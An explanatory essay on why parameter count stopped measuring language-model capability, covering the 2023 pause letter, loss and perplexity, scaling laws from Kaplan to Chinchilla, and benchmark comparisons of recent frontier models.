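# What "more powerful" means for frontier language models, and why parameter count stopped measuring it

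## What would a definition of "more powerful" have to do?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. People use them to answer questions, write, program and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Legislators, AI companies and campaigners have written rules and proposals that apply only to models above some level of power. To apply them, someone has to decide when one model is more powerful than another, and there is no agreed way to do this.

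The best-known attempt to draw such a line is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from new technology. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months, but it did not define "more powerful". It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

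Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) raised the obvious objection: "we don’t even know what “more powerful than GPT-4” means." It replied that most researchers currently regarded the total computation in a training run as a good proxy (an easily measured stand-in) for power. A pause could therefore apply to training runs above some threshold, though the document gave no number. Elsewhere it described the pause as one on models "larger than GPT-4", which most readers would take to mean size. Within ten days, then, the same demand had been expressed in terms of power, computation and size. These terms pick out the same models only as long as bigger models trained with more computation are also better.

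There is still a need for a measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for a different one, based on how well a model predicts text. According to Mint's *Explained*, he also wants developers to commit to common limits based on this and other measurements.

### How a language model is made and used

A model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The parameter count is how many of these numbers the model has. Before training, the parameters are more or less random and the predictions are useless.

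In pretraining, the first stage, developers run a very large body of data through the model. At each position, the training software compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. Pachocki describes most other techniques in the field as ways of harnessing the intelligence this process produces. He calls the process training a "compressor", which is equivalent to training a predictor because a token the model expects takes few bits to store, so a better predictor can store the same text in less space.

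All later training is called post-training. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of the answers they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in all this training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

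Inference is the use of the trained model, with its parameters fixed. The model produces one token, adds it to the text and predicts the next until the answer is complete. Each token takes some computation, so a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers uses more inference compute than one that answers at once, and it may also do much better. A model's abilities thus come partly from pretraining, partly from post-training and partly from how much compute it uses at inference, and a measure that covers only one of these will miss what the others add.

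One number, the loss, sums up how well a model predicts. It is the average, over the tokens of some text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose the text starts with "The" and continues "cat", "sat", "down". A model gave those three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 as it reached them. With natural logarithms its loss is

(0.693 + 1.386 + 2.079) / 3 = 1.386.

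A second model gave the same three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. Its loss is (0.693 + 0.693 + 1.386) / 3 = 0.924. Lower is better, so the second model predicts this text better than the first. A model that gave probability 1 to the right token every time would have a loss of 0. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. If the first model had given "down" a probability of only 0.001, its average loss would have risen to about 3.0.

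Loss is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. The perplexity is 4 for the first model and about 2.5 for the second. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as an even choice among four tokens. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI measures it on held-out data, which is text the developer has kept out of training so that a model cannot score well by having memorised it.

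### Four tests for a definition

An operational definition specifies a measurement that anyone can use to decide whether a term applies. When a mineralogist calls quartz harder than calcite, they mean that quartz scratches calcite and not the reverse, which anyone with the two stones can check. "More powerful than GPT-4" had no such measurement, and the answer in the FAQ was a first step towards supplying one.

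For the purposes of a law, a company policy or a pause, a definition of "more powerful" should pass four tests.

1. Outsiders can measure it. A regulator, an auditor or a rival company has to be able to obtain the figure, or at least check it, without taking the developer's word. A "public and verifiable" pause is impossible otherwise.
2. It is available before or during training. The institute wanted to stop training runs. A score that exists only for finished models arrives after the thing it was meant to prevent.
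3. It orders any two models. For models A and B it puts A above B, B above A, or the two level, and it never goes round in a circle by putting A above B, B above C and C above A.
4. It tracks what people care about. When the number goes up, the model should be able to do more of whatever made people want a rule in the first place.

The 2023 letter did not require the full ordering, because it compared every new system only with GPT-4. But a fixed reference model soon becomes outdated. A rule meant to follow the frontier, or to hold several companies to the same pace, has to compare the newest models with each other.

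A definition can easily pass some of these tests if it gives up on others. Training compute is a single number that a developer can plan in advance, so it can rank models early, but it may not track anything people care about. A trial of the finished model on real work stays close to what people care about but comes too late to stop the training. Loss falls between the two. Developers can follow it during pretraining, but Pachocki concedes, in Mint's account, that it does not correspond directly to any task people care about, and that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

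### What "powerful" can mean

People who agree that a model is powerful may mean quite different things, and a measure that tracks what one of them cares about may not track what another does.

Some people call a model "more powerful" if it does a wider range of tasks acceptably well. Others mean that it performs better on very hard tasks. The second meaning matters more to a mathematician with an unsolved problem than to most office workers, who have little use for a model that proves theorems.

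A third meaning is the length of the work a model can do on its own. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests other companies' models, has an evaluation called AA-Briefcase in which models work through multi-week projects with many linked tasks and thousands of source files. A model that answers short questions very well can still lose track of such a project.

Economic value is also different, because it depends on speed and price as well as success. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model it released in September 2026, gives an example from OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer. In simulations, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The score doesn't include time, though an employer would probably care more about the 35 minutes saved than the seven points gained.

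"More powerful" can also mean more capable of harm, which is why most of the rules exist. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%, both without the safeguards it adds to its products. OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. The version it launched refuses the more advanced cybersecurity requests, such as writing a proof-of-concept attack.

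Capacity for harm depends partly on what surrounds the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as configurations of one model. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards that prevent it from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Because they are one model, the two have the same size, training compute and pretraining loss, but a person with bad intentions could get more help from Mythos 5.1, which has fewer safeguards. A rule could treat the two differently if it applied to products rather than models.

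### Generality in place of intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue against defining "more powerful" as having more of a single underlying quality such as intelligence. They find three assumptions in the usual talk of intelligent models: generality, that we want systems which do well on many tasks; stability, that some fixed set of tasks is enough to show ability; and realism, that one real inner capacity explains success across tasks. In their view, evaluation needs only generality.

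Dhar and colleagues define generality formally. Each model M has a performance f(t) between 0 and 1 on every task t, and a distribution Q gives how often each task comes up. The generality of M is its expected performance over Q. They add a thought experiment in which three engineers each build a robot that should play handball, badminton and polo. The first uses only handball and badminton as the test, and the robot fails at polo. The second looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and finds no single quantity that serves all the games. The third optimises across the three sports and succeeds without needing a fixed test or a notion of athletic intelligence. The example illustrates their position but does little to prove it, since they stipulate how each robot turns out.

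Their empirical evidence is also fairly light. They plot models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that many treat as an intelligence test, beside the models' ratings on LMArena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. The two rankings differ, which shows that the puzzles don't predict which answers people like. But because people can prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one, this doesn't show which ranking is the worse guide to ability.

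Two models can have the same average score even though one fails on trivial tasks and the other fails only on the hardest. A rule based on the average will treat them as equals and predict badly once the mix of tasks changes. Dhar and colleagues therefore order tasks by difficulty, plot success against difficulty, and measure generality as the reciprocal of the curve's spread. By this measure, a model is general if its successes are concentrated among the easier tasks and drop off sharply as difficulty rises, rather than being scattered.

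This formula works as a measure of how regular a model is, but as a measure of power it can rank models wrongly. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 1, another solves every task up to difficulty 4, and neither solves anything harder. The formula gives the first a generality of 3.46 and the second 0.43, so the weaker model scores eight times as high even though the stronger one can do everything it can and more. A measure of power therefore has to include the average again, which makes it depend on the distribution Q.

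Nobody has a list of all the tasks in the world with their frequencies, so Dhar and colleagues ask only for a diverse and representative sample at the time of evaluation. They want many tasks in the sample because averaging over n independent tasks cuts the estimation error by a factor of about √n, so a hundred tasks give an estimate roughly ten times tighter than one. But someone has to choose which set of tasks the sample should represent, and that choice does much to determine which model comes first. Their case for leaving intelligence out of the definition still seems right to me for writing rules, because a legislator can write a workable definition without settling whether any model is intelligent.

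### Two models that nobody can simply rank

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, both released in the first days of September 2026, show how much a comparison of two models depends on the choice of tasks. Both companies have newer models. By late November, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was discussing GPT-6.2, and Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* mentioned Fable 5.2. But the September models have good published results side by side.

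Astra is ahead of Fable 5.1 on research mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) made of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the catalogue of Erdős problems, chose ones whose solution would be "worthy of a paper in a high-level journal" if a human had produced it (quoted in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). The model must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check each step. It gets one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time. Fable 5.1 solved none of the problems. A pre-release version of Astra solved two, disproving one conjecture with a counterexample for $218 and proving another for $247.

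Astra's two successes are unlikely to be luck, although a margin of two to zero could be on its own. Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets, and across all attempts Astra solved the first problem six times out of six and the second four times out of four. The evidence that Fable 5.1 cannot solve them is weaker, because it had only one attempt at each and had to produce a complete Lean proof within the budget.

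Fable 5.1 leads Astra by nearly eight points on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many academic fields. With tools, Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% and Astra 57.2%. These figures come from OpenAI's launch page, and a company has little reason to exaggerate a rival's lead. A gap of only a point or two would mean little, because the page gives each model's best score at any effort setting and OpenAI ran its own models in its research environment.

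Combining many tests does not remove the disagreement. Epoch AI's *AI in math* puts Astra ahead on its general capabilities index and behind on the software engineering version. The Artificial Analysis index on OpenAI's page puts Fable 5.1 ahead overall.

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős, solved out of 68 | 2 | 0 | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% | 87.8% | OpenAI |
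| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 57.9% | 55.8% | OpenAI |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% | OpenAI |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1.1 | 61.2 | 65.7 | OpenAI |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 166 | 164 | Epoch AI |
| Epoch index for software engineering | 164 | 167 | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found in May that, across most generations, Claude models had done better on software and worse on mathematics than their general score would suggest, though the gap in mathematics may be narrowing.

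One model dominates another if it is better on every task. (A looser version allows ties, provided that the model is better on at least one task and worse on none.) Dominance would settle which model is more powerful, because every reasonable average would put the dominant model first, whatever the choice of tasks and weights. Neither Astra nor Fable 5.1 dominates the other, since each is better on at least one task.

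Dominance is a partial order. If A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C, so the relation never runs in a circle. But some pairs have no order. Suppose there were only two tasks, and A scored 80 and 60 on them, B 70 and 50, and C 60 and 90. A dominates B, but C scores lower than both on the first task and higher than both on the second, so dominance doesn't place it above, below or level with either of them. A definition that can order any two models has to provide a total order.

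A single exception is also enough to break dominance. Astra does better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every line of OpenAI's launch tables with a score for both models. Yet Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.6 Sol still led all other models in the quality of its presentations on AA-Briefcase. The more tasks anyone tests, the more likely such an exception becomes.

This hardly matters for models several generations apart, because the exceptions will be few and unimportant, but a limit on the frontier has to rank close competitors. To rank Astra and Fable 5.1, a definition must specify how much solving an Erdős problem counts relative to answering a page of exam questions. The scores don't determine that weighting, so someone has to choose it, and the choice depends on which sense of "powerful" the rule is about.

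## Why did parameter count once track capability?

From about 2018 to 2021, language models with more parameters usually did better on most tests. People could therefore use parameter count as a rough measure of capability, mostly without having to decide which tasks mattered.

Language models grew very quickly between 2018 and 2022. Erdil (2024) recounts in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018 and GPT-3 had 175 billion two years later. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion, and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with 17 billion, came in between. Google's PaLM reached 540 billion in 2022, according to *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024). That is about 4,600 times the size of GPT-1 but only about three times the size of GPT-3.

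Size was a fair guide to capability because not much else varied. Nearly all of these models were transformers, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and most used every parameter for every token. GPT-3 had the same design as GPT-2 apart from a change to its attention layers, the parts of the network that let each token draw on earlier ones. Developers also trained on much the same public web pages, books and Wikipedia articles. They usually compared models straight after pretraining, or after a little fine-tuning for one task, so differences in post-training had little effect on the comparisons.

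There were exceptions even then, such as Google's Switch, which the 2023 survey *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* lists at 1.5 trillion parameters, far more than GPT-3. Switch was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) called Microsoft and NVIDIA's 530-billion-parameter model the largest "monolithic" language model, which left models like Switch out of the comparison.

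### What GPT-2 and GPT-3 could newly do

Before GPT-2, researchers usually pretrained a language model and then fine-tuned it on thousands of examples of the task they wanted it to do. GPT-2 could attempt some tasks without fine-tuning. For instance, it could translate a little between French and English, although OpenAI had tried to filter non-English text out of its training data and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

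GPT-2 did many of these tasks badly. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that GPT-2 correctly answered only 4% of the questions in a test called Natural Questions. GPT-3 answered 14.6% with no examples and 29.9% when the prompt included some worked examples. In few-shot learning, as this use of examples is called, the model's parameters stay fixed and it picks up the task from the prompt.

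Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 and seven smaller versions of it, the smallest with 125 million parameters. All eight had nearly the same design and trained on 300 billion tokens, and their average score across 42 benchmarks rose with size. Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3 doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the training text also grew, from 40 to 570 gigabytes according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021).

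On some tasks, such as arithmetic, the difference was large. The version with 13 billion parameters got two-digit additions and subtractions right only about half the time. The full model got every two-digit addition right, and 80.2% of three-digit additions. A search of the training data found only 17 of the test's 2,000 three-digit additions, so the model had not simply memorised the answers.

The researchers also tested whether people could distinguish short news articles written by each version from articles written by humans. People were right 76% of the time for the smallest version and 52% for the largest; guessing would give 50%. But the version with 350 million parameters fooled people more often than the one with 760 million.

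### The scaling laws of 2020

A few months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) expressed the relationship between size and loss as a formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text, and measured each model's loss on text it had not seen. They didn't count the parameters that represent the vocabulary and each token's position, because the trend was cleaner without them.

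For models with as much data and training as they could use, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N as follows:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

This is a power law, which means that increasing N by a given factor cuts the loss by a fixed percentage, whatever the starting size. The exponent, 0.076, is small, so doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by 5%, and a tenfold increase cuts it by 16%.

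The formula predicts a loss of about 2.74 for a model with 150 million parameters and about 2.30, or 16% less, for one with 1.5 billion. Perplexity falls from about 16 to about 10, and the next tenfold increase in parameters brings it down to about 7.

Two other findings made parameter count look like the right number to track. The network's shape hardly mattered. When Kaplan and colleagues changed the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few percent. Although the models had trained only on web text linked from Reddit, their loss on books and Wikipedia fell in parallel with their loss on that text as they grew.

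The paper left open whether a lower loss would improve performance on useful tasks. GPT-3 was the first large test of this. The loss stayed close to the predicted trend as compute grew another hundredfold, and scores on most tasks rose too, though not always smoothly. On ANLI, a difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another, every version smaller than the full GPT-3 did about as well as guessing, and nobody could have predicted from the loss curve when that would change.

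### From parameters to training compute

Kaplan and colleagues also gave a simple way to estimate training compute from size. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. That makes 2N operations for a model with N parameters. Training also has to work out how to adjust each parameter, by running back through the network, and this takes about twice as much computation again, or 4N. The total is 6N operations per token. For D tokens of training data, the training compute C is therefore

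C ≈ 6 × N × D

For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues used the more exact figure of 174.6 billion parameters:

6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

The approximation leaves out the part of the attention calculation that grows with the length of the text, which Brown and colleagues put at typically less than 10% of the total for the models they looked at. It also assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. Google's T5 used only half of its parameters for each token, so its factor was 3 instead of 6.

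The formula shows why the effects of size and compute were so hard to separate. All eight versions of GPT-3 were trained on the same amount of data (D), so the largest had about 1,400 times as many parameters as the smallest and took about 1,400 times as much compute to train. Either difference could explain why it did better.

Even in 2020, training compute did not have to rise in proportion to parameter count. RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model with 355 million parameters, had processed 2 trillion tokens in training. The 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 was more than seven times as large but took only about 12% more compute to train.

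### Why developers spent their compute on size

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on less data or a small model on more. Kaplan and colleagues recommended the large model. They found that the loss during training was roughly the sum of two terms, one that depends on the size of the model and one that depends on how many times training has updated its parameters:

L = (size term) + (training term)

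The size term falls by only 16% when the model becomes ten times as large, while the training term falls by 83% with ten times as many updates. The training term therefore soon becomes so small that more training gains little. Most of the remaining loss is in the size term, which only a larger model can reduce. By their calculation, a developer should stop training when the loss is still about 10% above what the model could reach with unlimited training, and use the compute saved to make the model bigger.

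As compute C grows, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times as large and train it on about twice as many tokens. The paper concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

OpenAI took this advice. The GPT-3 paper credits Kaplan and McCandlish with predicting that a giant language model would bring further gains, and with using scaling laws to guide decisions about its size and data. Others also built very large models without much more data. Microsoft and NVIDIA's Megatron-Turing NLG had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but trained on slightly fewer tokens (270 billion). BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, trained on 366 billion tokens. *BLOOM* (2022) explains that its developers added the last 25 billion only after new research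 had revised the scaling laws in favour of more data.

When models train on roughly the same amount of data, training compute is roughly proportional to parameter count. Parameter count therefore allowed a decent guess at a model's training compute, and from that at its loss and likely rank on most benchmarks. Parameter count, compute and capability rose together largely because developers used additional compute to train larger models on roughly the same amount of data.

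### What the correlation never showed

The eight versions of GPT-3 are good evidence that scaling up a fixed recipe makes a model more capable. Because all eight used the same recipe, they are not evidence that a larger model will beat a smaller one with a different recipe, which we would have to assume to rank models from different companies by parameter count.

Kaplan and colleagues had already found that network design could affect performance. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network, using the same number of parameters and the same training data. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers at predicting tokens near the start of a text, but worse on later ones. A transformer variant that reuses its parameters several times did slightly better than an ordinary transformer of equal size, but used more compute.

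Even with a fixed design, size did not determine the loss. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimates that a developer could make a model 0.6 to 2.2 times the most compute-efficient size and reach the same loss with at most 20% more compute. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ in size by a factor of more than three.

Post-training could also outweigh size. On Natural Questions, a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters, fine-tuned for question answering, scored 36.6%. GPT-3, which was about 16 times as large, scored 29.9% with examples in the prompt. But fine-tuning didn't always make up for a smaller model. On TriviaQA, another test of factual knowledge, GPT-3 scored 71.2% and the T5 model scored 60.5%.

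No theory established how far the trend could be trusted. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged this, and calculated that their formulas would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. Five years later, *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still described the reason for the power law as unclear.

Parameter count did correlate with capability, strongly enough to mislead people. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied statistical methods for extracting a model's underlying capabilities from its benchmark scores. When he applied them to a large public collection of results, the main "capability" they extracted was largely a stand-in for parameter count. This is a good reason to expect larger models to score higher on average, but it is weak evidence about which of two particular models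 will score higher.

Megatron-Turing NLG shows that a much larger model could be only slightly better. It set several records, but most of its scores were close to those of GPT-3, which is a third of its size. The scores below are percentages from Smith and colleagues.

| Test | GPT-3, no examples | Megatron-Turing, no examples | GPT-3, with examples | Megatron-Turing, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
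| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.20 | 76.56 | 86.40 | 87.15 |
| PiQA (everyday physical tasks) | 81.00 | 81.99 | 82.30 | 83.19 |
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 78.90 | 80.24 | 79.30 | 82.42 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 70.20 | 73.01 | 77.70 | 78.85 |
| RACE-h (exam reading comprehension) | 45.50 | 47.94 | 46.80 | 47.94 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a text) | 60.50 | 78.20 | 77.50 | 84.83 |

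With no examples in the prompt, the gain was less than three points on every test here except BoolQ, where it was nearly 18. Format may partly explain the BoolQ gain, since it shrank to about 7 points once both models had examples to follow.

These results are consistent with the scaling law. The formula predicts that a model three times as large will have a loss only about 8% lower, and Megatron-Turing NLG also trained on a tenth fewer tokens than GPT-3. The exponent therefore implied a modest improvement, and it would have been badly wrong to assume that 530 billion parameters made the model three times as powerful.

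Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, scored 71.6% on RACE-h with examples, while the larger Megatron-Turing NLG scored 47.94%. The two tests used different prompt formats, so the gap may come from the prompt, the training or both.

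## Why did parameter count stop tracking capability?

In March 2022, DeepMind published results for a language model with 70 billion parameters that beat its own Gopher, which had 280 billion, on nearly every test. Over the next few years, developers found other ways to improve models without adding parameters, and a way to add parameters without making models much more expensive to run. Most of the leading companies also stopped publishing the size of their models.

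### More data in a smaller model

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla model in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and training tokens, and trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they fixed the compute at nine levels and varied the model size at each. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size. It was high for very small models and also for very large ones, which used up the compute before processing much text.

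These lowest points showed that size and data should grow together, so a developer who doubles the parameters should also double the tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended increasing size faster than data. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed this partly to their using the same learning-rate schedule (the plan for making smaller adjustments as training goes on) for short and long runs, which made the short runs look worse than they could have been.

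Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as it trains on more data. With the values they published, the formula is

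L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion and trained on 1.4 trillion. Their predicted losses are

Gopher: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99

Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

Gopher has a smaller size term than Chinchilla, but its data term is nearly five times its size term, so more parameters could have helped it very little. Training the two models took similar amounts of compute. The approximation 6 × N × D gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla.

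The published values turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the position and colour of the dots in one of DeepMind's charts, and found that the formula fitted them badly. One reason was rounding, since the paper gave the exponent for data as 0.28 when the fitted value was 0.2849. The other was that DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early, as the original researchers confirmed. Taken literally, their fit recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20. The corrected formula is

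L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

"Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt" refits the loss formula from the third method in the DeepMind paper. The refitted formula recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the paper's other two methods. It predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. The gap is about half as large as under the original formula, but Chinchilla, the smaller model, still has the lower predicted loss.

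Models that differed by only a few hundredths of a point in loss differed much more in their test scores. The scores below are percentages from Hoffmann and colleagues.

| Test | Chinchilla (70 billion) | Gopher (280 billion) | Megatron-Turing (530 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6 | 60.0 | – |
| BIG-bench (average of 62 tasks) | 65.1 | 54.4 | – |
| BoolQ | 83.7 | 79.3 | 78.2 |
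| Winogrande | 74.9 | 70.1 | 73.0 |
| LAMBADA | 77.4 | 74.5 | 76.6 |
| HellaSwag | 80.8 | 79.2 | 80.2 |
| PiQA | 81.8 | 81.8 | 82.0 |

Megatron-Turing NLG had more than seven times as many parameters as Chinchilla but beat it on only one of these tests, by 0.2 points. On MMLU, Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four.

Besides training Chinchilla on more data than Gopher, DeepMind used a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different mix of training text. A smaller experiment gives cleaner evidence. Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models with 10²¹ FLOP each and the same batch size, learning rate and proportions. One had 4.74 billion parameters, close to what Kaplan and colleagues would have recommended, and the other had 2.80 billion. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

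The largest models of the time were therefore far too big for the compute their developers had. DeepMind estimated that a model the size of Gopher would have needed 5.9 trillion training tokens, nearly 20 times as many as Gopher was trained on, for that size to be the best choice for the compute used.

### Why developers train small models for so long

Training on twenty tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. It leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Inference takes about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters, so a popular model can use more compute at inference than it did in training.

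Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added this cost to the calculation. For a given loss, they looked for the size and amount of data that minimise

total compute = 6 × N × (training tokens) + 2 × N × (inference tokens)

Suppose a developer wants a model that matches a Chinchilla-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens for users. Inference would take 5.2 × 10²² FLOP with the 13-billion-parameter model and 2.8 × 10²² with a 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller model has to train on more data to reach the same loss, but this adds only about 0.7 × 10²² FLOP. The developer therefore saves 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 17% of the total compute for training and inference.

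The saving grows with demand. If a model must match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and process 10 trillion tokens in use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data, which saves 28%. Sardana and colleagues used DeepMind's uncorrected values, so the corrected ones would change the exact percentages but not the reason for the saving.

This only works if a small model keeps improving as it trains for longer. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, and found no point at which more data stopped helping, although some researchers had suspected that below a certain size no amount of data would be enough. They used up to 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest models and up to 1,000 for the rest. The gains did get smaller, and a formula fitted only to runs with ordinary token-to-parameter ratios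 predicted larger gains than they found.

According to Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of published models, Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens in 2023 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion nine months later. Data and training compute both rose more than sevenfold while parameter count stayed the same. In December 2024, Erdil reported that Llama 3.3, also with 70 billion parameters, had a better overall benchmark score than the original GPT-4, which he estimates had 1.8 trillion.

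Llama was part of a broader trend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that the ratio of training data to active parameters had grown by a factor of 3.1 per year since 2022 in models with downloadable weights. Recent ones had been trained on about 20 times as much data per parameter as the Chinchilla rule suggests.

### Mixture-of-experts models have two sizes

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers of an ordinary, or dense, model with sets of smaller networks called experts. A router sends each token to only a few of them. All the experts have to be available, so the total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, while the computation per token depends on the active count, which is the number of parameters used for that token.

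The ratio between the two counts was about four in Grok-1, which xAI released in late 2023, and is well over ten in some later models. The figures below are in billions of parameters and come from Epoch AI's table.

| Model | Date | Total | Active | Total divided by active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | 314 | 79 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | July 2024 | 405 | 405 | 1 |
| Hunyuan-Large | November 2024 | 390 | 52 | 7.5 |
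| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 | 37 | 18 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1,000 | 32 | 31 |

Total parameter counts have kept rising. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), a study of how many facts models can recall, lists Kimi K2.6 at about a trillion parameters and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion.

Which of two models is larger can depend on whether total or active parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V3 has more total parameters than Llama 3.1 405B but fewer than a tenth as many active ones. A rule for models with more than 500 billion total parameters would cover DeepSeek-V3 but not Llama, while a rule for models with more than 100 billion active parameters would cover only Llama.

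Training compute scales with the number of active parameters, not the total. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as much. Using DeepSeek-V3's total parameter count as N in the formula 6 × N × D, where D is the number of training tokens, would overestimate its training compute by a factor of 18.

### Distillation and low-precision weights

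Distillation trains a small "student" model to match a larger "teacher" model. In the simplest version, the teacher generates a large amount of high-quality text and the student trains on it. If the developer has access to the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next tokens, the student can train on those too. The student then learns more from every position, because the probabilities show how plausible the other tokens were, while ordinary text shows only which token came next.

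A distilled model's ability therefore depends partly on the parameters of the larger model it was distilled from. Erdil thinks OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled from larger models, but neither company has published enough detail to settle this.

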